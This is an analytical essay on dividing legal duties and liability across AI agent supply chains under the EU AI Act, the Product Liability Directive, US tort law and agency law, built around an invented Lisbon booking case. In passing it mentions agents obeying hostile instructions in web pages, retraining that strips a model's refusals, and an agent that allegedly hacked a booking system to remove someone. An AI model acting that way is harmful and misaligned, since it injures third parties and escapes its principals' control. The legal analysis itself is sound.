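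The third of these chains is an agent that coordinates several sub-agents, each with its own model, and calls outside web services. Schnurr mentions a financial adviser whose sub-agents analyse data, plan trades, execute them and evaluate risk. Such an agent might consult a search engine. The search company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system, and the two companies would struggle to sign an agreement when the connection exists only while the task runs. The open-source exemption doesn't usually help either, because a website can be free to use without being released under an open-source licence.

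Even suppliers that are known in advance can be numerous. Taken literally, Article 25(4) calls for an agreement between the provider and each supplier. Suppose a company buys a recruitment agent from a vendor. The agent uses four sub-agents from four other firms, and each of those firms uses one model and two tools, all from separate outside suppliers. If the buyer is the system's provider, it needs 17 agreements: one with the vendor, four with the sub-agent firms and 12 with their suppliers. It may not know who those 12 suppliers are.

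Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts. The buyer would then need one agreement, the vendor four and each sub-agent firm three. The total is still 17, but this is much more realistic because each agreement is between companies that already do business with each other. However, a warning from a model company has to pass through the sub-agent firm and the vendor before it reaches the buyer. If each of these three companies sends or forwards warnings 80% of the time, the buyer receives only about half of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 80% is invented, but some loss at each step is likely, particularly when a company in the middle does not recognise that a warning matters.

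The proposal also has a legal weakness, because Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This protects a search company from duties it never knew about. But Article 25(4) contains almost nothing about what a sub-agent firm can demand from its own model company, so the information passed along a chain depends on what the private contracts further up require. The proposal therefore relies on every link in the chain but applies the legal duty only to the last one. Schnurr recognises this gap and asks the Commission for guidance.

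Under Schnurr's proposal, suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses, much as first providers can under Article 25(2). The study sensibly adds that a disclaimer should not release a supplier that has a contract for the high-risk system if its marketing or the circumstances show that it knew of that use and accepted it. A provider's requests to a supplier would have to serve a specific duty under the Act, and the provider could ask for more about components that have a greater influence on the system's risk. The provider of a recruitment agent could therefore ask much more of the company that supplies its model than of the firm that supplies its calendar tool.

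### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A company can also change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it on additional data. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission explained when this makes the company a model provider with duties under Article 53. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the change must significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the company generally becomes a provider if its own training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

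This threshold is high. If the original training took 6 × 10^25 operations, a company would need to use more than 2 × 10^25 of its own, which by itself exceeds the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the company does not know the original figure, it can use a third of the relevant general threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company that qualifies has duties only for its modification, so it would add its new data and training methods to the original documentation.

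Adding tools alone does not meet this test, because it involves no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The same is true of adding a new prompt, a memory or a sub-agent. The test is about changes to the model, and whoever connects a model to tools has built a system around it. So although the test mentions "capabilities", a payment tool does not meet it by changing what an agent can do. In CMS's example, a company that puts a model into a chatbot under its own brand, with modest fine-tuning, remains only a system provider.

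The distinction keeps thousands of small software companies out of rules that they could not follow, but it also leaves some of the changes that matter most for safety outside the law for models. For example, the harness made a large difference to attacks in the HarnessRisk tests, but building any of those harnesses would not make a company a model provider. The rules for systems do not fully close this gap, because they apply only to high-risk uses. The indicator based on computation also misses some important changes. A short course of training that removed a model's refusals would use far less than a third of the original computation, so an authority would have to rely on the broader question of whether the change had significantly altered the model's risk.

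Companies still lack a comparable explanation for systems. *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in September that the AI Office planned separate guidance on how duties apply to the different companies in the chain. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* later promised guidelines during 2026 on both the value chain and substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) described both as still in development in June, and the Commission does not appear to have published either by early December. Article 25 will apply to uses such as recruitment in about a year, and companies are probably now negotiating many of the supply contracts that will be in force then.

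### What companies disclose when nobody makes them

The case for sharing duties depends on companies passing useful information to each other. The AI Agent Index is the best available evidence on how much they disclose voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, act on its surroundings and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be a public product that needed no programming skill, and either attract wide interest or come from a prominent or valuable company. The sample had 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

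Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, for a total of 1,350 entries. They used only public sources, such as manuals, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents' behaviour. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The team then gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

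The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). For the entries about safety, the figure was 135 of 240 (56%). If both counts define an empty entry the same way, only 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%) were blank. Companies therefore describe their products quite fully and mainly leave out the information a customer would need to judge the risk. Most of the agents also do not identify themselves as AI by default, either to users or to the outside services they deal with. A supplier such as the reservations firm may not know that it is serving an agent, and so may have no reason to warn anyone about agents.

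These figures are limited as evidence about supply chains. The index recorded only information about the agent, so a company gets no credit for what its model provider has published. It also leaves out private documents, which are what Article 25(4) concerns. The sample favours large companies and popular products, so it reveals little about small vendors. Still, a small customer with no special access is likely to see roughly what the researchers saw, and voluntary disclosure is not enough for that customer.

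### Secrets, bargaining power and contract terms

Some of the silence has legitimate reasons. A list of a tool's weaknesses would help an attacker, and test results could help a competitor. The AI Act accepts that suppliers need not give up their trade secrets, although a provider may need some of the same information to show that its system is accurate and robust. Schnurr suggests matching the method to the sensitivity of the information:

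| Information | How the supplier would share it |
|---|---|
| What a component is for and how it generally works | Publish it, stating the version |
| Test results and performance in a particular use | Give it to the provider under a confidentiality agreement |
| Internal procedures, sources of data, serious security weaknesses | Show it to a regulator or a trusted outside body, which checks it on the provider's behalf |

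The supplier would send some of this information, such as a warning about a new fault, without being asked, because the provider cannot ask about a fault it doesn't know about. For models, the form in the Code of Practice is a natural starting point, though Schnurr expects high-risk systems to need more than the form contains.

Using an outside body is promising. METR has already reviewed confidential evidence from Anthropic and published its own conclusions. But that took expert staff and a developer willing to share its files, and a firm that supplies a hotel-booking tool may offer neither. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the provider also lacks a clear legal basis, since Article 25(4) describes help that the supplier gives to the provider. Schnurr thinks guidance could allow it, but that seems optimistic because the Commission's guidelines cannot change who is owed a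 duty under the Act.

Unequal bargaining power may be harder to fix than secrecy. A small software company usually accepts a large model provider's standard terms or finds another supplier. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience in which software providers shifted risk management onto their users, who often had much less practical control over the risk. A supplier's terms might offer a tool without warranty, limit what the supplier will pay if it fails, and make the customer cover claims from outsiders. Such terms do not change who owes a duty to the regulator under Article 25, except where a company has only rebranded a system, but they can still determine which company bears the cost. If that company is small, it may be unable to pay, and the supplier that could have prevented the fault has less reason to do so. Product liability law determines whether an injured outsider can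 claim directly from the maker of a faulty component.

The Act's main remedy is mild: it lets the AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms. These would save time when both companies want a fair agreement and give a small buyer an official text to cite, but a powerful supplier could ignore them. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a stronger rule, which the final Act left out. Under that rule, unfair terms that a supplier imposed on a small company would not have been binding.

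Schnurr also expects some help from the market, since providers of high-risk systems will prefer suppliers that make compliance easier. This could work well for calendars, databases and payment tools, where buyers have many alternatives, but it is less convincing for models. Nearly all the agents in the index ran on models from three families, so a buyer that dislikes one model supplier's terms has only a few others to try. The written agreement offers somewhat more protection. On Schnurr's reading, the two companies cannot waive Article 25(4) once it covers the supplier, and their agreement must be enough for the provider to comply. A regulator could therefore object to an agreement that gave the provider almost nothing, but probably only after the provider had struggled with it.

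Cooperation is most likely to fail after a serious incident, when each company has a reason to say as little as possible. The provider of a high-risk system must report and investigate the incident. The Act places no equivalent duty on the provider's suppliers, so their help depends on Article 25(4) and the agreement under it. Schnurr recommends that agreements state in advance what happens if a supplier cannot or will not provide information. The study also supports a shared database of incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity, which could reach companies that have no contract with each other. A database would spread lessons from an accident, but investigators would still need the supplier's records. Companies would do better to agree on access to those records before an accident, when neither side knows which of them will later want to withhold information.

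## The view that the makers should pay for the harm

Contracts between suppliers can determine which company pays, but they give nothing to a harmed stranger who never signed one. That person needs a liability rule, and many lawyers would direct the claim at the companies that made the model and the agent.

Herbosch (2025) sets out the economic argument in *Liability for AI Agents*. A company that must pay for accidents will spend money on preventing them as long as prevention costs less than the accidents would. If it doesn't have to pay, the victim bears the loss and the company has little financial reason to be careful. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, so it is usually the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The developer can also spread the cost of prevention over all its customers through its prices, and it has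 the test results and records that a victim would need to prove a fault.

The argument is strongest when the harm falls on third parties. A business that buys an agent can compare products and reject a bad one, which puts some pressure on the makers. The other Keller in the invented Lisbon case could not do this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter liability, also emphasises harm to third parties over harm to customers.

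### Finding the cheapest preventer

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the booking agent makes 200,000 cancellations a year and one in 5,000 cancels the wrong person's booking. That makes 40 wrong cancellations, and at an average loss of €1,500 each, the expected loss is €60,000 a year. Any one of three parties could take a precaution that prevents 80% of these errors and saves €48,000 a year.

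| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost per agent if one agent uses the model | Yearly cost per agent if 100 similar agents use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Train and test the model to ask when names match | €900,000 | €9,000 |
| Software company | Check who owns each booking | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Customers | Spend a minute finding the booking number, valued at €15 an hour | €50,000 | €50,000 |

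If only one agent uses the model, the software company's check is the only precaution that costs less than it saves. With 100 similar agents, the model company can prevent the harm most cheaply, because it pays for the training once and every agent benefits. The change comes at 60 agents, when the €900,000 training works out to €15,000 per agent.

American courts use a similar comparison, the Learned Hand test, to decide whether someone was negligent. A company fails the test if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm. With 100 agents, the model company and the software company would both fail if neither had acted, although one precaution is enough. Once the model company has retrained its model, each agent causes only €12,000 of harm a year. If the software company's check caught 80% of that, it would prevent €9,600 of harm but still cost €15,000.

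The two kinds of liability differ in who pays the remaining €12,000. Under negligence, the model company owes nothing because it has taken reasonable care, so about eight strangers a year bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the company compensates them and could recover the money by charging 6 cents more per cancellation.

Courts rarely have such exact figures. The example also leaves out the reservations firm, which holds the booking records and might be able to prevent the error more cheaply than anyone. Companies can correct some misplaced liability by contract. Software companies could pay the model company for better training, for instance, but that is harder when 100 of them have to agree. Anyone who proposes that "the maker" should pay therefore still has to specify which maker.

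### Software as a product in EU law

The EU already makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of carelessness, and it will soon apply this rule explicitly to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law for products first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old law, but an agent released earlier may come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it, because the preamble treats such a product as new.

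Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Germany's new law takes effect on 9 December and expressly covers software and AI. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. A private person normally cannot enforce a directive against a company until the state has written it into national law, so Austrian victims may have to rely on older law at first.

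The directive counts software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The preamble names providers of AI systems as manufacturers. No article mentions general-purpose models, but a model built into an agent appears to fit the definition of a component, which includes intangible items. These rules don't depend on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the directive treats a booking agent the same way as a recruitment agent.

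A manufacturer is responsible for a defective component if it built the component in or authorised someone else to connect it. Merely making a connection possible, or recommending a brand, does not count as consent. The software company would therefore be responsible for the reservations firm's sub-agent, but probably not for a tool that a user adds through MCP. A digital service also counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

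The table applies these rules to the Lisbon companies, on the assumption that the stranger's loss is of a kind the directive covers.

| Company | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Software company | Manufacturer of the agent, responsible for its own design and for the components it built in |
| Model company | Manufacturer of a component, liable if the model is defective and made the agent defective |
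| Reservations firm | Provider of a component, liable on the same terms for its sub-agent |
| Travel firm | Manufacturer too if it puts its own name on the agent and so presents itself as the maker |
| Payment company | Not liable, since its tool worked correctly |

The travel firm could also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying the agent without the software company's consent and then making it available to customers. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a danger. Giving a booking agent control of guests' door locks would probably qualify. The firm could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its modification had not affected.

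If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. No contract can reduce what a company owes the victim, but a company that integrates a small software firm's component can agree not to seek a contribution from that firm. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability either, which matters for agents that follow hostile instructions hidden in web pages.

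### What makes an agent defective

The victim still has to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after release, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. According to the preamble to the European Union's directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing warnings. The existence of a better version is not enough to prove a defect.

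It is less clear how courts will treat an agent that is usually right. One wrong cancellation in 5,000 may be a better record than a human clerk's, so the software company could argue that its agent is as safe as anyone can expect. The stranger could reply that the public expects any booking system to check who owns a reservation before cancelling it. The stranger's argument seems stronger here because the missing check was obvious and easy to add. It would be weaker if the agent had made a rare error that no simple check could have caught.

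Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. That defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that runs its agent in the cloud usually keeps this control for as long as it offers the service.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company that never tested its agent cannot use its ignorance as a defence. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and may introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if they can justify them in the public interest.

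### Evidence and presumptions

The directive gives victims several ways around the difficulty of proving what happened inside an agent:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets and require a clear presentation, and the defendant may have to compile a new document from its records.
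3. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

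The defendant can rebut each presumption. In a case about AI, the claimant can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the system works.

These rules connect regulatory duties with compensation. If the provider of a high-risk agent omits logging required by law, a court can presume the agent was defective. The booking agent has few such duties, so the stranger would rely more on disclosure. The imaginary one-page document for that agent recorded a wrong cancellation in one of six trials with matching names, which would be valuable evidence.

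### When the victim has lost only money

The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Only natural persons can be compensated. Victims can also recover financial losses that result from covered damage, such as lost wages after an injury.

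The other Keller lost €4,000 but suffered no injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, which, according to the directive's preamble, does not by itself trigger liability. This Keller might argue that the cancellation corrupted data, namely the booking record. But the reservations firm used that record in its business, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if someone also uses it privately. The claim would therefore almost certainly fail. If an agent had instead turned off a family's heating in winter and the pipes had burst, the directive would cover the repairs.

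This is a large gap for agents, since much of their work involves bookings, purchases and payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction between physical harm and lost money, and reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case that closely resembles the Lisbon one. A man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person. The person removed would probably have no product liability claim, even under the EU's rules.

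The stranger in Lisbon can still use national law, for example by suing the agency that sold the apartment for breach of contract. A claim against the software company would usually require proof of fault, and some countries restrict such claims for purely financial losses. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about reviving it (Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

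### Claims against developers in the United States

The United States has no equivalent directive, and most liability law comes from the states. Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no state court has clearly resolved whether software counts as a product, and that only ordinary negligence clearly applies to AI developers. A federal court in Florida allowed a case against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in 2025, but the parties settled before trial.

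If courts treat an agent as a product, a victim can claim a **design defect**, which generally means that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Courts often weigh the risks of the chosen design against its usefulness and the cost of an alternative. The software company in the Lisbon case would struggle to defend its design, because its software already asked for approval of payments and could have done the same for cancellations. The claim against the model company is harder, because the stranger would have to show that a different way of training the model was practical and would have reduced the error without making the model much less useful.

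A **failure to warn** claim concerns what the maker told its customers. If the model company knew that its model confused people with the same name, it should have told the software company, which could then have added a check. But a warning helps only if the recipient can act on it, and the stranger in Lisbon would never have seen one. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch also notes that the risks of complex AI systems are difficult to describe fully.

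A victim can bring a **negligence** claim whether or not the agent is a product. The claim concerns how carefully the company designed, tested and released the agent, and the victim must also show that the company owed a duty of care. It can cover failures that product liability misses, such as careless security that lets someone steal a model, or an accident while a company is using a model internally.

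It may be impossible to know whether better testing would have prevented a particular mistake. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice law, under which a patient can recover part of the loss when better treatment might have helped. If careful testing would have had a 60% chance of preventing the Lisbon cancellation, the stranger would receive 60% of €4,000, or €2,400.

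Purely financial losses are also hard to recover under American negligence law. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer. Under current rules the customer might get nothing, because the developer usually has no duty to prevent purely economic harm. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This could help the person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class, since hacking a booking system is a crime. It might not help the other Keller, because cancelling the wrong booking by mistake is neither a crime nor an intentional wrong. Ramakrishnan's alternative, a duty based on what consumers and third parties can clearly expect of a safe system, would suit the Lisbon case better.

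Ramakrishnan also proposes a malfunction rule. If an agent behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that a court can similarly infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the car's data.

### Refining the law or replacing it

Herbosch believes existing law needs only targeted changes, because today's agents resemble ordinary products in most respects and courts have long dealt with complicated products and uncertain causes. The most important change would be to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which is a flaw that arises in production, such as a crack in a bottle. American law already imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, but courts usually treat errors from training as design defects, which require more proof. Herbosch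 also considers strict liability appropriate for highly complex applications such as self-driving cars, whose users cannot properly judge the risks.

Other people would still be responsible for risks they understand. Herbosch's examples include a doctor who relies on an AI tool while knowing its error rate, and a client who replaces a lawyer with ChatGPT despite warnings. The public might also pay part of the cost of early accidents, because an imperfect product can lead to better ones that benefit people who never bought it.

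This is a persuasive answer to the claim that AI makes liability law useless, but it leaves much of the supply-chain problem unsolved. For simplicity, Herbosch treats everyone who supplies the software as one "developer" and expects the same principles to divide liability among them. In the Lisbon case, dividing liability is the main difficulty. The training-data proposal could make it harder, because the stranger would have to show that poor data, and not the software company's instructions, led the model to choose the wrong Keller.

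Supporters of strict liability would avoid some of these arguments by making companies pay without proof of a defect. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can injure people even when everyone is careful. American law makes people who do such things pay for the harm regardless of their precautions, so a jury would not have to decide what counts as reasonable AI research. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might share this liability, but acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data.

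*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a narrower proposal, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. These developers would be strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or a billion dollars of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Companies that only deploy or integrate a model would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to them. These rules answer the earlier concern about bargaining power, but only for catastrophes.

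Interest in such rules grew after the break-ins of 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. But law professor Ryan Calo thinks that without new legislation, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges consider AI socially useful.

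In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that the policy might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last effect is plausible because a model company that had to pay for mistakes in other companies' harnesses might prefer to sell its own booking agent, which it could control.

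Ramakrishnan objects that liability can discourage the research that everyone else depends on, because a developer that investigates a danger and writes down the results may be creating evidence against itself. The EU's directive reduces this problem by letting a court presume a defect if a company hides its test results, but a company that never ran the tests has no results to disclose. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate their models' risks properly. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a different remedy, a "carrot" that would give companies immunity in return for outside audits and transparency. That could produce better documents, but it would leave victims to pay for the harm.

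### Uses the model company did not foresee

Model companies can object that they don't know what their customers will build. The same model may write poems for one customer and cancel apartments for another, so it seems unfair to make its developer insure every product built on it.

But liability rarely requires a company to foresee the exact accident. Even without knowing about the travel firm or either Keller, the model company could expect that a model sold for use in agents would search records, and that some records would contain the same name. Herbosch argues that the type of output from existing AI systems is generally foreseeable, even if a particular answer is not. The more a company promotes its model for work with tools, the weaker its claim that it could not foresee this kind of accident.

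The objection is stronger when the danger comes from the product around the model. Under the EU's directive, a component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product was due to that product's design or to instructions from the product's manufacturer. The model company could point out that the software company allowed cancellations without approval. Whether that would be enough depends on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is the missing approval step, the model company is probably not liable. If it is the model's tendency to treat the first matching name as the right person, the model itself may be defective, and both companies could be liable.

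Testing the model in other harnesses could help decide this, because the model would look like the cause if it chose the wrong record in every harness, but not if it did so only in the software company's. The earlier experiments suggest that many cases will fall between these extremes. Joint liability protects the victim in such cases, since the companies can argue about their shares after one of them has paid.

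### Models that anyone can download

Developers that publish their models' weights can also object that they no longer control the copies others download. Making them pay for harm from every later use could discourage releases that benefit researchers and small companies.

The EU's directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Publishing software in an open repository is not in itself a commercial activity. If the software company used such a model, it would be responsible for any defect in it, and the victim could not claim from the model's developer. This is reasonable because the software company chose the model and can test it, but a small company may be unable to pay the compensation.

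The exemption may not cover the best-known open-weight models. A company might give away the weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service, which looks like commercial activity. Some licences also restrict how people may use a model, but the European Union's preamble describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute.

A developer outside the exemption can still argue that a defect arose after release, in a copy it could no longer update. Someone who retrains the model to remove its safeguards and then supplies it to others may become the manufacturer of the modified version. But the original developer could remain liable for a defect already present when it published the weights.

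The Future of Life Institute would go further for catastrophic harm. Under its model bill, a developer that publishes weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any later use or modified version, for five years after release. The five-year limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives insurers an end date for the liability. Because the developer cannot recall the weights, it has to take most of its precautions before release. For example, it could pay experts to remove the safeguards from a test copy and see what the model can do without them. Liability gives the developer a reason to run that test, and to keep the weights private if the results are bad.

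## The view that whoever puts the agent to work should pay

Sometimes a victim can get nothing from an agent's makers, for instance because the developer published the model for free or the software company has gone out of business. On this view, whoever put the agent to work should pay for its mistakes. In the invented Lisbon case, that is the travel firm, which chose the booking agent, allowed it to cancel stays and earned money from the customer it served. The firm should pay for the agent's mistake as it would for a careless clerk's.

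Liability also affects whether anyone uses an agent for a task. In the earlier example, wrong cancellations cost strangers €60,000 a year across 200,000 cancellations, an average of 30 cents per cancellation. Suppose the agent saves the travel firm 20 cents per cancellation compared with a clerk who never makes this mistake. If strangers bear the losses, the firm will use the agent, although the average cancellation costs strangers 10 cents more than it saves the firm. If the firm has to pay, it will keep the clerk or demand a better agent. If makers had to pay, they could raise their prices, but a flat price would charge a firm that lets the agent cancel anything the same as one whose staff check every cancellation.

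The best-known case of a business being held liable for what its chatbot told a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly replied that passengers could claim the discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to refund the difference. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which the tribunal understood as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

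Moffatt was a customer, so the tribunal could easily find that the airline owed a duty of care. The other Keller has no such relationship with the travel firm and has lost only money, which makes a negligence claim much harder. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Still, few businesses would now want to repeat Air Canada's argument, and some accept the cost without a dispute. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the head of an online company who used AI for customer service and honoured the wrong prices it quoted.

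### How the law treats human agents

The comparison with a clerk comes from agency law, which applies when one person, the principal, has another act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An "agent" in this law is a person or a company. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the rules. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting, has since written about AI. Duke Law School's *Scholarly Works* lists the 2026 article "When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency".

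A principal can become responsible in several ways. The table applies them to a human clerk who made the same mistake as the booking agent.

| Basis | When the principal is responsible | The clerk in the Lisbon case |
|---|---|---|
| Express authority | The principal told the agent to do it | No, unless the travel firm named that booking |
| Implied authority | The agent reasonably understood the act to be part of the task | Yes for the customer's own June stay, probably not for a stranger's |
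| Apparent authority | The principal led an outsider to believe, reasonably, that the agent had authority | Possibly, if the reservations firm relied on the travel firm's assurances about the clerk |
| Ratification | The principal accepts the act afterwards, knowing the facts | Yes, if the firm learned of the mistake and chose to stand by it |
| Employment | An employee wrongfully harms someone while doing the job | Yes, if the clerk was careless, since cancelling bookings was part of the job |

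Implied authority matters because no instruction covers everything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of Desai and Riedl's article, gives the example of an agent who must send an urgent parcel and has no instructions about cost. The agent probably has authority to use an expensive courier. Under the Restatement, an agent lacks authority for an act if the agent "could not reasonably have believed" that the principal's instructions covered it.

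The last row is an example of vicarious liability, in which one person answers for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that the scope of that relationship limits the principal's responsibility. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals who want to avoid paying therefore usually argue that the relationship never existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. A client can also point out that the person who did the work was an independent contractor. Clients tell contractors what to achieve but not how, and are generally not liable for the contractors' methods.

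### Where the comparison with an employee breaks down

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another has committed. If a clerk negligently cancels a stranger's booking, the employer is liable. Software owes nobody a duty of care, so strictly speaking it cannot be negligent, and there is no wrong for whoever uses it to be liable for. A court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been careless, but that would be a new rule.

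Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a new rule of roughly this kind, which would make the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents liable in circumstances like those in which a human principal is liable, and only for foreseeable harm. Kolt would also hold an agent built for a particular field to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. The booking agent would face the higher standard because it only books travel.

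Another difficulty is that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court, as the law firm FKKS points out in *Agentic AI Part II*. A travel firm that has paid for a clerk's mistake can discipline the clerk, and a human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal. Neither remedy works on software. Some scholars would therefore make AI agents legal persons, as companies are. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), replies that corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude that attributing an AI's acts to people through agency law achieves what legal personhood is supposed to achieve. This seems right for compensation,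 because an AI agent with legal personality but no money could not compensate the stranger in Lisbon either.

The comparison also assumes that an agent takes instructions from one principal at a time. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, the law divides even complicated human arrangements into pairs of principal and agent, but trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour at once. A shopping agent might favour certain sellers because of settings its user never sees. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that agency law cannot yet deal with such hidden influences, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

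Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it instead as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, such as agents that exceed their authority or serve someone else's interests. Part of their solution is for companies to limit the requests they accept through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program makes requests of another. In the Lisbon case, an interface that let each agency cancel only its own sales would have kept the booking agent within its authority better than the threat of dismissal does a clerk. They would also train models to follow the duty of loyalty that human agents owe, which they think computer science has neglected. These measures could prevent many accidents, but they don't settle who pays for the rest.

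### When the supplier is the agent

Agency law fits more easily when the supposed agent is the company that supplies the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Chang (2026), in an essay for the *Stanford Law Review Online*, notes that the complaint named only Workday, the supplier, and no employer.

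Mobley sued in February 2023, and Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. In July 2024 she let part of an amended complaint proceed, because federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents and the employers had allegedly handed Workday the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

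The theory's future was still uncertain when Chang's essay appeared in September 2026. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision had ended courts' deference to federal regulators' reasonable readings of unclear laws in June 2024, and executive orders and reversals by regulators followed. Chang therefore defends the theory using the common law of agency, which does not depend on regulators' views. Chang would also distinguish suppliers that take a substantial part in hiring decisions from those that only provide a tool.

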